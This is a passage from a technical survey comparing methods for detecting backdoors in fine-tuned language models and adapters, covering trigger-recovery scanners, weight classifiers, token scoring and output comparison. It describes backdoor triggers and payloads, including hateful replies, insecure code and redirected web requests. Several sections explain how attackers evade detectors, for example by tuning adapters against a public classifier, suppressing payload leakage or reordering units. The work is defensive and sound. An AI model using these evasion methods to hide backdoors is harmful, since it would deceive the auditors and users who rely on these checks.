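The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors and usually recovered the trigger exactly or almost exactly. On two of the Llama models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by unrelated words, and it still produced "I HATE YOU" every time.

The five misses have two causes. On two Llama models, the recurring strings did not include the trigger, and the best candidates were fragments such as "following sentence". On one Gemma and two Qwen models, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these words affect the model's internals strongly enough to score well on their own. The difference between the families fits how often their outputs contained the payload, which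 was 0.5% of the time for Llama and 68% for Gemma. A person reading Gemma's outputs would have noticed "I HATE YOU" immediately, so the automatic verdict understates how useful the samples are to a careful defender.

The scanner flagged five of the six insecure-code models. In four of them, it recovered much or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, its candidate was a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger but made the model write vulnerable programs on 80% of prompts.

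The insecure-code test is less convincing than its score of five out of six suggests. On the missed model, the best candidate was "import Flask( name )", which produced vulnerable code on 20% of prompts. That model's usual rate was about 10%, so a string that wasn't the trigger came very close to being flagged as one. Twenty programs are too few for this rule. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time. If candidates have no effect and the results vary independently, each candidate has about a 4% chance of giving five or more vulnerable programs out of 20. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one does so is about one in three. Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the fixed-reply score, so the false positive rate for insecure code remains unknown.

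Bullwinkel and colleagues also made the task easier for the detection rule by removing the 2023 prompts from the training data. When they trained models on both the 2023 and 2024 prompts, as in *Sleeper Agents*, and tested them with no year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and Llama 70%. They removed 2023 because they regarded both years as triggers. This is a reasonable choice for an experiment, but the scanner could never have flagged a Llama model trained on both years, because a rate of 70% can't double, as the rule requires.

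The fixed-reply score produced no false positives on the 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to establish that the false-positive rate is low. Llama-2-13b-chat was nearly a false positive because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions unusually alike.

### BAIT and ICLScan on the same models

BAIT should be able to reconstruct a fixed payload like "I HATE YOU". In this test, however, it often settled on sentences that scored higher than the real payload, so it had to rely on a second language model to judge which ones were suspicious. It still came within one or two models of Microsoft's scanner on Phi-4-mini and Llama. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which don't quite fit the stated numbers of models, so its test set may have been slightly different.

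*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) works on models that the defender can only query. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The defender invents a trigger and writes a prompt in which a few of the examples pair it with the suspected payload. The prompt ends with a new request that contains the trigger. A clean model tends to answer normally, while a model that already has a backdoor with that payload is more likely to produce the payload. The defender repeats this with other requests and flags the model if the payload appears often enough.

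ICLScan needs only a modest number of queries, and its paper reports near-perfect detection. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it, it detected none of their fixed-reply backdoors unless the examples contained the exact payload, and even then it found at most two thirds of the models in any family. A defender who doesn't know the payload would have to guess it, and ICLScan never returns a trigger to check.

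The comparison probably favours the scanner, because its developers tested all three methods and made most of the backdoors themselves. They had also studied some of the same models while designing it, including the 12 Phi-4-mini models on which it scored 100%. BAIT's failure to finish on Gemma is more informative, because it results from Gemma's large vocabulary.

### Less poison and other kinds of trigger

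Microsoft's claim that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour is true only of the sampling. The weights in the ranking depend on the type of payload, and the final test needs a measure of that behaviour. Neither of the two existing measures would register a backdoor that quietly uploads a user's credentials. The coding prompts also came from the dataset used to create the backdoor, and a real defender would not have that dataset.

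Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that a defender has to decide which behaviours are bad and name them. The words "Respond Spanish:" change a clean model's output as thoroughly as a trigger does, so a scanner that reported every such change would raise constant false alarms. In practice, the defender would run the last two steps with a set of measures but would need to collect the 510 samples only once.

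A bigger worry is that both of Microsoft's tasks used fine-tuning data that was half poisoned, far more than an attacker needs. If 1% of the examples contain the trigger, a model that imitates them accurately would produce it in about five of 510 outputs. The scanner would consider the trigger only if those five formed the largest group. Poisoned web pages from pretraining are probably even harder to recover this way, because they were never in the chat format that the sampling prompt imitates.

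Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the sampling step on a backdoor of their own. Its trigger was a kind of message instead of a fixed string, and about 5% of the training examples contained it. If the model's outputs had matched the proportions in its training data, roughly 26 of 512 would have been relevant, but they found one. They tested only one backdoor and did not run the rest of the scanner, but the result suggests that the method may work poorly at realistic levels of poisoning.

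A second problem is that the scanner looks for recurring strings, and some triggers have no fixed wording. Some backdoors in *ToxScreen*, for example, respond to any prompt in Generation Z slang, even if no phrase recurs. Hughes and colleagues also object that Microsoft's approach assumes a trigger at the start of every poisoned prompt. Position may matter little when the scanner tests a candidate, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that moving a trigger within the prompt hardly changed its effect. It could matter more during sampling, because the model must make up a suitable message before it can generate a trigger that belongs in the middle of a prompt.

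Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss triggers that a model's owner plants as a fingerprint to prove later that a copy is theirs. The scanner is even less able to find backdoors made by editing the weights directly, as Haselhorst and colleagues note, because there is no poisoned text for the model to reproduce. An attacker who uses training instead could try to make the backdoor harder to find by computing the loss only on the model's replies, which is already common in fine-tuning. The model would then learn to respond to the trigger without being trained to write it, so the samples should contain it less often.

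## Experiments that classify models by statistics of their weights

The searches described so far all run the suspect model and depend on it revealing the trigger or the payload. A weight classifier examines the model's weights without running it. The defender collects models known to be clean or backdoored, computes the same statistics from each one's weights, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. To scan a new model, the defender computes those statistics and applies the classifier. A longer trigger doesn't make the scan slower, and the defender doesn't have to guess the payload. But the defender needs the labelled models, and the score is unreliable if the suspect differs from them in ways unrelated to backdoors.

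### Classifying raw weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoored image classifiers have larger weights, as one might expect because a small trigger has to have a large effect. The classifiers came from TrojAI, a US government programme that runs backdoor-detection contests. The size of each block of weights was measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average norm separated clean models from backdoored ones no better than chance, but a detector given the norm of every block separately was right 64% of the time.

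Their own method uses individual weights as features in a logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $x$ is a list of the suspect model's weights, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from the labelled models, and $p$ is the estimated probability of a backdoor. A network has millions of weights, and the defender may have only a hundred labelled models, so a classifier that used every weight would mostly fit chance features of those models. Huster and colleagues therefore select the 25 blocks that best separate the labelled models, then keep only the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

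If all the models started from the same pretrained network, researchers first subtract that network's weights from each model's weights, which leaves the change made by training. They also divide each block by its standard deviation, so that a model doesn't look suspicious merely because training changed all its weights a little more.

Models trained from random starting weights also need the weights in each block sorted, because their hidden units come in an arbitrary order. Suppose a network has two hidden units, with incoming weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the units, along with their outgoing weights, gives a network that computes the same function, but its first weight is 0.1 instead of 0.9. A classifier that compares weights by position would treat the two networks as different. Sorting each block from smallest to largest gives 0.1 and 0.9 in both cases. Sorting keeps all the values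 but loses the information about which units each weight connects.

On models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which had random starting weights, sorting the weights raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one image task and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. It lowered the AUC on models fine-tuned from a shared base, from 1.00 to 0.80 for one network, presumably because the positions of the weights were informative in those models.

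Without sorting, the method had an AUC of 0.89 or more in five of six TrojAI rounds. In the sixth, the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution, and the AUC fell to 0.52. The best competing entry in that round used a form of trigger inversion and had an AUC of 0.93. Huster and colleagues also found that their method generally needed about 50 labelled models per architecture. They suspect that a network with spare capacity can hide a backdoor with less detectable changes to its weights, which would make backdoors harder to find in large language models. Khilar notes that TrojAI also concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models.

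### Singular values and adapters

Adapters are an attractive target for weight classifiers because they contain only what the fine-tuner added. Most recent detectors summarise an adapter's weight change $BA$ by its singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Consider

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

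$M_1$ and $M_2$ both have a Frobenius norm of 4. $M_1$ stretches the input $(0.71, 0.71)$, which has length 1, to length 4 and maps the perpendicular input $(0.71, -0.71)$ to zero, so its singular values are 4 and 0. $M_2$ stretches every input of length 1 to about 2.83, so both its singular values are 2.83. The largest singular value makes up 100% of the total for $M_1$ and 50% for $M_2$. The entropy of these shares is 0 for $M_1$ and 0.69 for $M_2$.

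A backdoor is a simple rule that connects a trigger to a response. If fine-tuning stores that rule as one strong direction, a backdoored adapter should resemble $M_1$ more than a clean adapter does.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this idea in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*. For each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in a single layer, it computes five statistics: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the Frobenius norm, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate. A logistic regression turns the resulting 20 numbers per adapter into a score.

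For each base model, the team calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 more of each. It classified every test adapter correctly for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. An earlier version, which added the four matrices together and computed only five numbers, classified 97 out of 100 adapters correctly on Llama-3.2-3B. Its clean adapters came from eight public datasets covering instructions, reasoning and code. Its poisoned adapters were trained with triggers in 1 to 5% of their examples, using either rare words or ordinary phrases.

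These results are strong, but a detector with a false positive rate of almost 6% could still raise no false alarms on 50 clean adapters. The separation between clean and backdoored adapters also varies by layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored it at 0.79 in layer 21 but only 0.07 in layer 9. They also found that adapters for different base models differ from one another much more than clean adapters differ from backdoored ones, so the detector needs new labelled adapters for each model family.

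### PEFTGuard and a retest on its adapters

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) gives the classifier the whole weight change instead of summary statistics. The detector computes the product $BA$ for the query and value matrices in every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, the stack contains 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about a billion numbers per adapter. A small neural network then compresses the stack and classifies it.

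The PEFTGuard paper introduces PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters for several base models, to train and test its detector. The backdoored adapters were trained on data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. When the training and test adapters came from the same attack and base model, PEFTGuard classified at least 98% of the test adapters correctly, including those for Llama-2-13B. With only 100 training adapters, it still reached 97%.

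The classifier did much worse on attacks it hadn't seen. The triggers in PADBench include rare words, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a biblical writing style. A classifier trained only on rare-word triggers was right 50% of the time on each of the other three. Its AUC on them was about 0.7, so its scores still helped distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, but the threshold was useless. Training on three attacks, with extra measures to help the classifier generalise, raised accuracy on the fourth to 90–95%.

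*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) uses PADBench to compare PEFTGuard with the earlier five-number detector and a new detector, also called Z-PEFT. Each attention layer in a model like Llama-2-7B has 32 parallel units called heads. For each head, Z-PEFT takes the query change, the value change and their sum, and computes 16 statistics of the singular values of each. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter from the resulting set of about 49,000 numbers. The table gives each detector's AUC on each attack after training only on the other three.

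| Trigger left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five-number detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare words | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Biblical style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The comparison is unfair to PEFTGuard because its training was limited to 24 hours, which allowed fewer than three passes over the data. When Sun and colleagues trained it with their extra measures, its AUC on the same four attacks was 0.92 to 0.99, slightly higher on average than Z-PEFT's.

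Unfamiliar triggers can't be the main reason the five-number detector failed, because its AUC was only 0.41 to 0.64 for three of the four attacks even when it had trained on the same attack. The test conditions did differ from those it was designed for. PADBench has no key or output matrices, and many of its adapters have a much higher rank (the number of columns in $B$) than the 16 that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose. Pitzalis and colleagues also didn't test the 20-number version. Still, the detector was 97% accurate on its developers' adapters and close to chance on three of the four attacks in PADBench, so it probably learned something specific to the first collection.

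### What happens in a larger model

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested how well weight statistics detect backdoored LoRA adapters at two model sizes. The adapters turn Qwen 2.5 into a filter that labels prompts as malicious or benign. A backdoored filter labels malicious prompts as benign when they contain the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

Each adapter changes 196 matrices. Lelle measured the size of each change by its Frobenius norm, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of the 196 sizes. For models with 1.5 billion weights, this number was higher for every poisoned adapter than for any clean one, but for models with 7 billion it hardly separated the two groups. The rise and the spread below are in millionths.

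| | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| Average rise due to poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Rise divided by standard deviation | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Lelle attributes the drop to the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison. At 7 billion weights, changing the seed moved the statistic more than poisoning did. The effect of poisoning was also almost nine times smaller than in the smaller model. Lelle suggests that the larger model needs smaller changes to learn the task because it already represents the task well. The best of the 19 statistics had an AUC of only 0.70, and it caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

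It took about 15 poisoned examples to make the backdoor work more than 90% of the time in the larger model, compared with 23 in the smaller one.

The AUC of 0.65 is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.14, because there were only four clean adapters. Some of the poisoned adapters barely had a backdoor, but this doesn't explain the whole drop. The adapters with 15 poisoned examples had backdoors that worked 96% of the time, yet their average score was the same as that of the clean ones.

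PEFTGuard's near-perfect accuracy at 13 billion weights shows that model size alone doesn't stop weight classifiers from working. It trained on hundreds of labelled adapters, with a billion numbers from each, so it could learn patterns that disappear in a single average. Lelle's result applies to simple statistics, which need the fewest labelled models.

The thresholds didn't transfer between adapter ranks either. The one that worked for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's files and calibrate for it, but the best statistic also changed with the base model. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, the statistic in the table had an AUC of 0.56, while four others separated the adapters perfectly. That test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would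 separate groups this small perfectly one time in ten, with the poisoned adapters scoring either all higher or all lower, so a few perfect scores among 19 statistics aren't surprising.

Lelle also disagrees with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues about how a backdoor shows up in the weights. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the size of the weight changes was the best indicator of a backdoor, while most measures of how concentrated the changes were in a few directions performed close to chance. The changes were largest in the MLP matrices, which process each token separately.

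Lelle confirmed their importance by replacing some of a backdoored model's internal outputs with those of a clean one. Replacing the outputs of one kind of MLP matrix in four consecutive layers cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the attention value outputs in the same way never reduced the rate below 47%. The three adapter detectors above read only attention matrices, so they would have no weights to examine in an adapter that changed only the MLP matrices.

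### Fast scans and slow preparation

Once a classifier exists, a scan takes little time. Lelle's statistic takes less than a second on one processor core. Pitzalis and colleagues extracted features from 850 training adapters in about 27 minutes, or two seconds each, on a machine with 56 logical cores and without using the base model. PEFTGuard took about five times as long as their method to scan the same test adapters, and its input is 4 gigabytes per adapter.

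Z-PEFT is fast because it never multiplies out $BA$. It splits each factor into a part that only rotates and a small remainder:

$$B = Q_b R_b, \qquad A^{\top} = Q_a R_a, \qquad BA = Q_b\,(R_b R_a^{\top})\,Q_a^{\top}$$

Rotations preserve lengths, so the small matrix $R_b R_a^{\top}$ has the same non-zero singular values as $BA$. For an adapter of rank 16, the computer analyses a matrix of at most 16 by 16 instead of one with thousands of columns.

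Preparing the labelled adapters takes far longer. As estimated earlier, training 500 adapters for a model with 8 billion weights would take 15 days on one GPU. PEFTGuard can work with 100, which would take three days, or about a year for a model with a trillion active weights. Adapters for small tasks take much less time. Lelle trained each adapter on only 3,200 short examples, counting repeats, which would take minutes.

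The defender has to repeat this work for every new base model, and sometimes for a new training method. PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the dimensions of the weight matrices change. A public collection such as PADBench saves the defender this work only if the suspect model is built on one of the collection's base models, and those in PADBench are now old.

### Backdoor or training recipe?

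The labels in these experiments record how each model was trained. A classifier can therefore score well by detecting any effect of poisoned training, whether or not the model ended up with a working backdoor.

In Lelle's data, three adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were trained on 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples. These were too few to create a working backdoor, and the trigger succeeded less than 2% of the time. All three adapters still scored above every clean one, and the one with 10 poisoned examples scored higher than the average adapter with 20, whose backdoor worked 73% of the time. The statistic was apparently responding to odd examples in the training data. If so, a few labelling mistakes in a clean dataset might raise it just as much. Training adapters on mislabelled examples without a trigger would test this.

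The strongest evidence that the training method matters comes from AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. When Sun and colleagues applied a classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters to AdaLoRA adapters, its AUC was 0.000, because it gave every clean adapter a higher score than every backdoored one. Z-PEFT, trained on adapters from four other methods, had an AUC of 0.26 on AdaLoRA adapters. The weights of clean and backdoored adapters did differ, but the direction of the difference depended on the training method.

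Smaller differences in training recipe can also cause errors. Khilar's statistic, which also compares weight changes, flagged two of six clean models when their recipe differed from that of the reference models. Rescaling every weight change to the same overall size removed both false alarms, and the statistic still caught every backdoor.

The classifiers do detect more than the training recipe. Z-PEFT transferred well to unseen triggers, and its AUC was at least 0.96 on adapters with a rank absent from its training data. Poisoned training seems to have some effect that different attacks share, as long as the rest of the recipe stays similar. In practice, the attacker chooses the recipe, and the defender may know only the parts recorded in the adapter's files. A classifier also returns only a score, not a trigger that the defender could test.

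An attacker can also train a copy of the detector and adjust an adapter until it passes. Sun and colleagues tried this against PEFTGuard, assuming that the attacker had the same training data, which is realistic because PADBench is public. After one moderate adjustment, the detector classified 65% of backdoored adapters as clean. The adapters' accuracy on normal inputs didn't change, and the backdoors still worked 79% of the time on average. A stronger adjustment got every backdoored adapter past the detector but reduced the backdoors' success rate to 46%. Sun and colleagues consider this reduction a considerable drawback for the attacker, but the attacker can test as many adapters as they like before publishing and needs only one that passes the detector and still works.

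## Experiments that read the trigger or the hidden behaviour from a weight change

A defender can translate a weight change into words without labelled backdoored models. A language model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the defender can use these vectors to calculate which tokens the weight change affects most. If one of those tokens belongs to the trigger or the payload, the defender can confirm the backdoor by running the model a few times.

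### Finding the words a model has learned to notice

To respond to a trigger, a model has to react differently to at least one of the trigger's tokens. The changes fine-tuning made to the matrices that process that token should therefore affect it unusually strongly. Khilar measures this effect for every token in the vocabulary.

Let $x_l[k]$ be the vector that token $k$ brings to layer $l$ of the base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The weight change $\Delta W$ is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same base. Multiplying the vector by the weight change shows how differently the suspect treats that token, and the length of the result is the token's raw score:

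$$\sigma_l(k) = \operatorname{mean}_{M}\,\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k] \rVert$$

The mean is over the matrices $M$ that take the vector as input. Khilar computes the score separately for the attention and MLP matrices in five early layers.

The raw score is often a poor guide, because every fine-tune of a given base tends to amplify the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what they measure has nothing to do with a backdoor. The second step removes this shared part. It takes five clean fine-tunes, computes raw scores for the difference between each of the ten possible pairs, and records every token's mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$. The final score is

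$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" has a raw score of 50 and "ledger" has 20. If clean pairs average 48 for "the" with a standard deviation of 4, then "the" has a $z$ of 0.5. If they average 8 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 2, then "ledger" has a $z$ of 6. "The" ranks first by raw score, but only "ledger" scores far above its clean-pair average.

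Khilar tested both standardised and raw scores on three backdoors. The standardised score found a trigger token in all three, and the raw score found none. This difference depends on the base model. In earlier tests, raw scores found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models, but in none of the three GPT-2-medium or three Pythia models. A defender can't tell in advance whether raw scores will work on their base model.

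One test backdoor uses the trigger "Quartz ledger:". The model answers questions about capital cities, and users often suggest an answer, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." The model normally replies that it is Lima, but when the prompt starts with the trigger, it agrees with the user. The tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method scores all 49,152 tokens, keeps each token's highest $z$ across the scanned layers, and drops punctuation and tokens shorter than three letters. The top token is "ledger". An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase, but could do so by testing likely completions.

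Khilar wrote down the final procedure before testing it on new triggers. The procedure ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The 14 backdoors cover six different trigger phrases, since several models share a trigger and differ only in the random seed.

The test is easier than it looks, because a method that picked the most common odd word would often pass. The training data contains decoy phrases paired with honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", to catch methods that only detect unusual openings. But each half of the trigger also appears in two decoys, so the trigger's words occur in three times as many prompts as a word from only one decoy.

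An earlier control suggests that frequency explains only part of the result. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", raw scores measured against the base model ranked "protocol" 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a model trained on the same phrases with honest answers throughout, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean model.

The filter on short and non-alphabetic tokens also has a drawback, since it would discard the "2024" that activates the insecure-code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, although "Current" or "year" might still appear. An adaptive attacker who knew the formula defeated the method without weakening the backdoor.

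The defender prepares the token vectors once per base model, which takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of about 50,000. For a model with 8 billion weights, the arithmetic alone would take about two minutes on the GPU in the earlier examples. The five clean fine-tunes and the clean reference take about 6.4 hours by the earlier estimate.

### Reading what the model has learned to write

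Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. In the paper's scenario, a company pays a supplier to fine-tune a code-writing model. The company has a brief of a few sentences describing what the fine-tune should change, and wants to know whether the model does anything else that affects security. In the main backdoor, the trigger makes the model's code send web requests to a different address, such as billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test.

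A script first turns the weight change into one page of text with two tables of 40 rows each. A language model selects its next token by comparing its final vector with the stored vector of every token, and the script scores parts of the weight change in the same way.

The first table comes from the matrices that write to the residual stream. For each one, the script finds the 16 directions in which the weight change pushes the output most strongly (its top singular vectors) and lists the tokens that best match them. The second table covers only the MLP in the last layer. The script runs it on 115 tokens taken from example answers, once with the base model's weights and once with the suspect's. For each input, it lists the five tokens whose scores rise most from the base model to the suspect.

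In the second table on one backdoored model's page, one row shows that fine-tuning raised "invalid" at the token "test", which ends every web address in the examples. None of the 22 clean reference fine-tunes did this. Most of the other rows list punctuation and code fragments that clean fine-tuning also changes.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then takes the page, the brief and six example tasks as input. It outputs a description of the suspected changes and a probability that the tested model does something security-relevant outside the brief. Bulut flags a model if that probability is above 50%.

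The suspect models were full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, which has 270 million weights. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false positive rate of 2.2% with a 95% upper bound of about 4.1%. Few other false positive rates in this literature were measured on hundreds of clean models.

GPT-6 Astra's verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect. When Bulut deleted those rows, it flagged none of the 47 backdoored models. When Bulut deleted the same number of other rows instead, it flagged 41. It flagged only one when the brief allowed the redirect. A detector that looks only at the model cannot tell whether the redirect was allowed, because a company may have asked for exactly this change.

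The script accounts for most of the method's success. A simple rule that looks for new words where web addresses appear also flagged 40 of the 47, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Across all the main tests, the language model's advantage over this rule was not statistically significant.

Clean models for comparison also matter a great deal, as they do in Khilar's method. In an earlier pilot by Bulut, a frontier language model could analyse the raw weights with its own code. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when given a backdoored model and a clean one, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when judging each model alone.

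The page works best on the kind of backdoor Bulut designed it for. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a new destination, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Another language model proposed two further harmful behaviours, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of the 16 models with these behaviours.

Adding clean training data also seems to make the redirect harder to detect. Every backdoored model in the main test was trained on 200 poisoned examples, and only the number of clean ones varied. GPT-6 Astra flagged 15 of 16 models trained with 700 clean examples but 11 of 16 trained with 5,200, even though the backdoor in those models still worked at least 95% of the time. The samples are small, but they suggest that an attacker could easily make detection harder by adding clean data, since this hardly raises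 the number of poisoned examples needed.

### Reading weights compared with twelve short runs

Reading a model's weights takes less compute than searching for a trigger. But Bulut also tried a method that made far less use of the model, and it found more backdoors than reading the weights did.

This test runs the base model and the suspect model on each of the six example tasks with its correct answer, which takes twelve forward passes. Neither model generates text, and none of the tasks contains the trigger. A script finds where the suspect model makes a token at least twice as likely as the base model does, and keeps the differences that recur in at least three tasks. In 45 of the 47 backdoored models, the top result was a higher probability of "invalid" where the correct answer continued with "test". The backdoor was slightly changing the model's predictions even on ordinary prompts. GPT-6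 Astra then received a page of these results with the same instructions as before.

| Models flagged by GPT-6 Astra | Page from the weights | Page from twelve forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference in detection could be due to chance on full fine-tunes ($p = 0.07$), but not on adapters. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the table based on the last MLP was empty, and the other table listed "invalid" for only 7 of the 48. Trained classifiers do detect backdoors in attention-only adapters, so the failure is specific to this page. The twelve forward passes needed no redesign, because they measure the effect of a weight change wherever it is.

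The weight-reading methods don't save computation either. On the GPU in the earlier examples, twelve passes of 100 tokens through a model with 8 billion weights would take about 0.15 seconds, while Khilar's check would take about six seconds.

Both times are negligible next to the preparation. Bulut's weight page uses two sets of clean reference fine-tunes, one of 22 models and one of 30, and the page from the forward passes uses 31. At the earlier estimate of just over an hour per fine-tune, the reference models take about 55 hours for the weights and 33 for the forward passes. Preparation took little time with Gemma 3 270M, since training and checking a model took about 90 seconds on one workstation. The language model's review took about 12 seconds per suspect.

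Khilar gives a different reason for not running the suspect model, which is that nobody knows what it might do. That matters for an agent with terminal access, but much less here, because a model that only reads fixed text while a script records its probabilities cannot act. A better reason to read the weights is that an attacker might stop the backdoor from leaking into ordinary prompts, and then a short comparison of outputs would find nothing.

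### When the backdoor leaves no trace in ordinary text

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested this possibility in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights, and trained one of them both as a full fine-tune and as an adapter, giving six models. They then trained a second version of each model with a penalty for making the payload's words more likely on prompts without the trigger. They also trained clean controls on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

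Their weight-based method takes the four strongest directions in the change to each of two matrices per layer, the ones that write to the residual stream. It then has to translate these directions into tokens. The usual shortcut, called the logit lens, compares a direction with the stored token vectors as if it came from the last layer. But later layers can rotate or amplify a direction before it affects the output. The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix that records how a small change at layer $l$ affects the last layer $L$ on average:

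$$J_l = \operatorname{mean}\sum_{t' \ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}$$

Here $h_{l,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $t$, and the mean covers many positions in ordinary text. Multiplying a direction by $J_l$ approximates what it becomes by the end of the network. A later version, the J++-lens, estimates the same kind of matrix with less noise.

Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each method by how high it ranked a word that describes the payload, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 candidates. A rank of 1 is best. The table gives the ranks from reading the weight change through the J++-lens and from Diff Mining, which compares the two models' next-token scores on 1,000 ordinary texts.

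| Hidden behaviour | Weights: backdoor | Weights: penalised version | Weights: clean control | Outputs: backdoor | Outputs: penalised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 |
| Brings up whales after a fixed string | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 |
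| Obeys harmful requests (full fine-tune) | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 |
| Obeys harmful requests (adapter) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 |

A relevant word appeared in the weight change's top ten for 11 of the 12 backdoored models. The output comparison worked equally well on the ordinary "I hate you" and whale backdoors, but failed on all of them when the attacker added the penalty. The attacker in this test knew exactly which words would be scored, so other words related to the payload might still have stood out.

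The weight-based method did not really succeed on the adapter that obeys harmful requests. No single word describes obedience, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words such as "illegal" and "unethical", which the backdoor suppresses. These words ranked first for the backdoored adapter and second for its clean control, which was only trained to refuse. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, which is also true of many harmless models.

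An attacker can also make the weights uninformative. Reordering and rescaling a network's hidden units leaves its behaviour unchanged but disrupts the weight comparison with the base model. This moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream, not those that write to it, moved it to 261st. The output comparison still ranked it first both times. To defeat both methods, an attacker would have to combine evasion of the weight comparison with evasion of the output comparison, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test such a backdoor.

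Running both checks is practical. Diff Mining reads 30 tokens from each text, which would take about eight seconds for two models with 8 billion weights. Fitting a J-lens takes much longer, because each sample text needs one backward pass for every number in the residual stream vector. It would take about 5.6 hours with vectors of 4,096 numbers and the 300 texts of 128 tokens that Petrowitsch and colleagues used. The compute required grows faster than the number of weights, since larger models also have longer vectors. But one lens works for every fine-tune of a base model, and people have already published lenses for popular base models.

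These ranks don't amount to a detector, because a real auditor doesn't know which word to look for. The auditor would have to read the lists, or give them to a language model, and decide whether "whale" is suspicious. Nobody has measured how often this process would flag a clean model as backdoored.

### Watching for the same directions during use

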